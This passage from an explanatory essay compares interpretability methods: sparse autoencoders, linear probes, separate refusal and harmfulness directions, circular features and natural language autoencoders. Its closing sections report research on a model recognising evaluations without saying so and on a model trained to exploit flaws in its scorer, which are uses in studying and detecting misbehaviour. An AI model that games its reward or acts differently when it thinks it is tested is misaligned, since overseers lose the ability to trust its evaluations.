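where λ is the price of each active entry.

This loss doesn't refer to any concept. The hope is that each of a model's activation vectors is a sum of a few features from a very large set, so that describing the vector accurately with as few entries as possible will recover those features. The sparsest autoencoders used in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) have about 131,000 entries, of which only 10 or 11 are active at a time.

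Each entry has a reading direction (a column of A) and a writing direction (a row of D). The names come last and are usually short descriptions written by a language model. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these descriptions.

### Named concepts as a common test

Such descriptions allow a direct comparison with probes. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 of them as concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two in the 9-billion-parameter one. They collected 144 training texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

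In the steering test, a language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
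| Autoencoder entry, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Poor descriptions, rather than missing concepts, explain much of the autoencoders' low score of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to pick the entry that best detected each concept, the average rose to 0.917, so a single entry from an autoencoder trained without labels came close to a supervised direction. Detection was also a fairly easy test, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

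The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoder entries, which fits the earlier distinction between directions for reading a concept and directions for writing it. Choosing autoencoder entries by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen thought this comparison underrated autoencoders. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for autoencoder entries that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and layer and used them to steer the larger Gemma model. Prompting still did better, but on several forums the steering scores came close to those that *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning (about 0.6 on this model).

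Their pipeline also filtered entries by how strongly they affect the output. Removing this filter made only a modest difference, so entries chosen by when they are active usually had the matching effect when steered. This is some evidence that the model uses these entries, but it covers only the best matches among many thousands, and the simpler labels also raised the scores for prompting.

If, as hoped, an autoencoder's entries are close to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should need less data than one built from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the larger Gemma model. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 entries whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

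They imagined a researcher who trains five kinds of ordinary probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the options didn't help. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. There was no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data, and none over logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

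On eight datasets with altered test inputs, such as translated sentences, the autoencoder probes often transferred worse than ordinary ones. One autoencoder probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room", but the description of one of its eight entries was about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant entry raised its AUROC by 0.024.

### Which is closer to the model's own features?

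These results are a good reason to use ordinary probes to detect concepts that people can already label. They don't establish that the probes are closer to the model's own features, because the tests measure agreement with human labels. If an autoencoder for the Othello network had an entry that exactly matched "mine" for one square, that entry would be nearly useless for predicting whether the disc is black, because its relation to colour reverses every turn. Even the mediocre linear probe for colour would predict this better, despite being further from the network's variable.

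Autoencoders are no better as a standard. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. Autoencoder reconstructions also lose a lot of information. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

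In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) measured how far the two approaches overlap in image models. They took their supervised directions from concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labelled concepts and then classify a picture from those predictions. They then approximated each supervised direction as closely as they could by adding positive amounts of the autoencoder's writing directions. Coverage is the share of the supervised directions' squared length that these approximations capture.

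For the image model DINOv2 and a large collection of photographs, coverage was 1% for a trained autoencoder and 87% for an untrained one. But a linear function of the trained autoencoder's entries explained 77% of the variance in the supervised concept scores, compared with 27% for the untrained one. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage alone is misleading, since random directions point every way and can combine to make almost anything.

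The earlier example with two coordinates suggests another reason for low coverage. Its features had writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the correct reading direction for feature 1 was (1, −0.75). The closest vector to that reading direction that can be made from positive amounts of the writing directions is (1, 0), so coverage is 1/1.5625, or 64%. An autoencoder that found both features perfectly would therefore score 64% against a perfect probe, while three arbitrary directions spaced evenly around the plane would score 100%. The supervised directions in the study are also reading directions, so coverage can be low even if they and the autoencoder agree on the features.

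Rocchi and colleagues also compared single entries with single concepts. The average match was 0.35 for the trained autoencoder and 0.16 for the untrained one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average includes entries with no counterpart among the labelled concepts, which lowers it. The trained autoencoder apparently contains most of the information about the human concepts, but often spreads a single concept over several entries.

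### One human concept, two directions

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, and earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a separate direction for harmfulness.

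Steering activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal classification of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues also found cases in which a model internally classified an instruction as harmless but refused it anyway.

If every harmful request in a probe's training data leads to a refusal and every harmless one to an answer, the labels can't separate harmfulness from refusal. The probe may then detect either one or a blend, as in the example where two features always had the same value. Adding harmless requests that the model refuses would separate them, but a researcher has to suspect that there are two variables before collecting such data. Harmfulness may itself divide further, since an informal study of the OLMo language models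 found that its subcategories had related but different directions.

### Circles and curves

A model can also represent a concept in a shape that a probe for a single direction can't capture. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define a feature as needing more than one dimension if it can't be split into parts that vary independently, as longitude and latitude might, or into parts that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because its two coordinates constrain each other but are usually both nonzero.

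To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder entries with similar writing directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They then moved the activations around a circle while a model solved problems in counting around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Monday. The output changed as predicted, so the models use the circles.

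Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. A linear probe can identify Tuesday perfectly, because Tuesday's projection onto its own direction is 1 and every other day's is at most 0.62. Probes for the other six days would work equally well, but their accuracy wouldn't show that the days form a circle. A linear probe for the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, would explain only about 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but are numbered 7 and 1. A researcher might conclude that the model represents days imprecisely, even though it represents them exactly.

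Steering in a straight line is also a problem because the line passes through points far from the activations for any day. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The interpretability company Goodfire found similar curves in Llama for weekdays, months, letters and ages, and found that the model's output behaviour follows matching curves.

Curved features are compatible with the assumption behind probing, because the angle around a circle in two dimensions is a fairly simple function of the activations. But a probe's designer must choose the right shape as well as the right concept, and Engels and colleagues found the circles by mapping activations first.

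### Features of the activations or features of the model?

A deeper problem is that autoencoders and ordinary probes both analyze activations without accounting for what later layers do with them. They may therefore find features of the activations, which are statistical patterns in the numbers, instead of the features the model uses in its computation.

Some patterns in activations come from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them separately, but in every training example the pair falls on a complicated curve. The activations will also show the curve. An autoencoder might divide it into segments, and a probe might read the position along it, although nothing in the network depends on the curve.

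In other cases the method finds the right content but divides it differently from the model. Suppose a layer represents a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four entries could use one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. It could also use one entry for each whole object, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty per object is 2λ for the first and λ for the second, so training favours the second.

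Probes can't show which way of dividing objects into concepts is the network's own. Suppose four objects combine two colours with two shapes, and their activations lie at the corners of a square. Linear probes can then read colour, shape and each of the four combinations without error.

Activations also contain by-products of how a network calculates. Suppose ten units jointly approximate x², and later layers read only the one combination of them that equals x². There are still nine other independent combinations of the units. A probe could probably recover x from the ten units, even if no later layer reads x from them.

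Interventions can help identify the features that matter, and they are the usual reply to this objection. But a direction that is merely close to the right one will also have an effect, and it is often unclear what the ideal effect would be. Relying on interventions also means accepting the main point, that activations alone are not enough. Newer methods use information from several layers or from the effect of activations on the output, but the simple versions have some of the same problems. For instance, a curve that the network ignores can pass unchanged from one layer to the next.

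Another reply is that it doesn't matter exactly how an autoencoder divides activations into features. If it finds "blue square" and "red square" rather than separate features for colour and shape, we have still learned that the model represents colours and shapes, and we can trace their effects on later layers using either set of features. Critics answer that the same defence would work for the raw coordinates, which contain everything the model represents but are unreadable.

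The second reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a model represents a picture as blue. It doesn't help with the curve or the unused reading of x, where a probe would detect something the computation doesn't use. These examples contradict the claim that a good description of the activations must also describe the model, but they don't show how common the problem is in large models.

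### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Unlike probes, autoencoders rely on the assumption that the features add up to the activations. This assumption can fail even when every feature is a direction, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal is a particular combination of them. Some of the model's circuits read the animals, and might look up facts about elephants. Other circuits read the attributes, and might connect furry animals with allergies or use the same size axis for houses.

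Both kinds of feature are linearly readable. If "elephant" is a vector of length 1, its typical coefficient on each attribute is about 1/√50, or 0.14. An elephant's activations have a component of 1 along the elephant direction. For another animal whose direction is unrelated, that component would typically be within about 0.14 of zero, and even the highest among the other 999 would usually be below 0.5. A threshold can therefore separate elephants from the other animals.

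Let f_i be the direction for animal i and g_j the axis for attribute j, with readings c_i and d_j. When one animal is present, we can write the activations in two ways:

a = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ (only the animal that is present has a nonzero coefficient)

a = Σⱼ dⱼgⱼ (the sum covers all 50 attributes).

Each sum already equals a, so adding them gives 2a. We could halve all the coefficients, but the elephant coefficient would then be 0.5, while the circuit for elephant facts reads 1. That circuit would seem to get half its input from "elephant" and half from 50 attributes. Every circuit about a particular animal has 50 connections if we keep only the attributes, and the circuit for furriness has up to 1,000 connections if we keep only the animals.

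One objection is that the attributes are the only real features here, and "elephant" is a name for a common combination of them. The model could not represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, or tell an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same attributes. On this view, a true elephant feature would need its own direction, separate from size or furriness. The objection is right about those limits, but if some circuits depend on exactly that combination, they are very hard to recognise from a description that leaves it out. A model could also represent a tiny elephant by adding some "tiny" to "elephant", with slight interference between the readings.

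This example is more favourable to probing than to autoencoders. A probe for "elephant" and a probe for "furry" could both match variables the model uses, and neither has to fit into a single list of parts. Hänni's ideal search through a complete list of the model's features would still work, as long as the features did not have to add up to the activations.

### Must there be a feature at all?

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a model's whole computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand. This is a stronger assumption than any single probe requires. There is good evidence that models represent many things this way, but that doesn't establish that they represent everything this way.

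The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representation, in which some part of a system stands for a fact or rule, from tacit representation, in which the system merely behaves as the fact or rule implies. A chess program might look up a rule for how knights move, or it might have many small circuits that together produce legal knight moves without storing the rule anywhere. AlphaZero might prefer a move because it led to better results in a long search through later positions. The program must eventually record the chosen move in some variable, but it may have no variable that represents the reason for choosing it.

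Even an explicit variable may have no simple meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which makes sense only to someone who understands the program. A feature's meaning can also depend on where the model uses it. In small Pythia models, some autoencoder entries help track whether a noun is singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activate them suggest a narrower meaning. A description based on those texts would miss the entries' role in grammar.

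It is also unclear what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" could be a concept of its own or a variation on "dog". This makes it harder to say in advance which concepts are "natural enough".

If the strong hypothesis is false, the probing bet can still succeed for concepts that a model represents explicitly. A tacit concept has no single variable for the probe to match, but the search will still return the prefeature with the lowest loss, and this might even predict the model's behaviour fairly well. A failed probe for deception would not be reassuring either, because a model might deceive people systematically without a readable variable for deception, just as evolution has made bacteria good at spreading their genes without giving them any internal representation of that goal.

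### Natural language autoencoders

Both probes and sparse autoencoders restrict in advance the form that an answer can take. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic removed most of that restriction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

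‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R turns text back into an activation vector.

The loss is low for any text that lets the reconstructor recover the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activations. The two networks train together, so they could develop a private code in which "table" means anger, and the loss would be just as low as with "anger". They could also achieve a low loss by copying the input into the text, because the reconstructor could then compute much the same activations again. A false statement doesn't raise the loss if the reconstructor ignores it. It can even lower the loss, since naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may bring the reconstruction closer to h.

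The text stays readable mostly because the verbalizer, before its main training, learns to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original text and guessed what a language model would be tracking at that point. A penalty then discourages large departures from this style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. With the summaries, explained variance rose from 0.3–0.4 at the start to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the networks don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

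The descriptions still contain many false claims about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims.

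The method can nonetheless reveal things that nobody would have thought to probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

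Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The descriptions contained such signs in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. The researchers treat the measure as a way to compare situations, not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

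In another test, automated investigators studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With natural language autoencoders, they could find the cause without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained knowledge of those flaws. Its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations.

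A verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can infer things from the activations that the original model never worked out. Hänni's restriction to simple functions was meant to avoid this problem. The verbalizer resembles the reporter in the diamond and vault example, except that its main training rewards reconstruction instead of agreement with human answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes and sparse autoencoders have less capacity to invent information in this way. They suggest using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing these with other methods.
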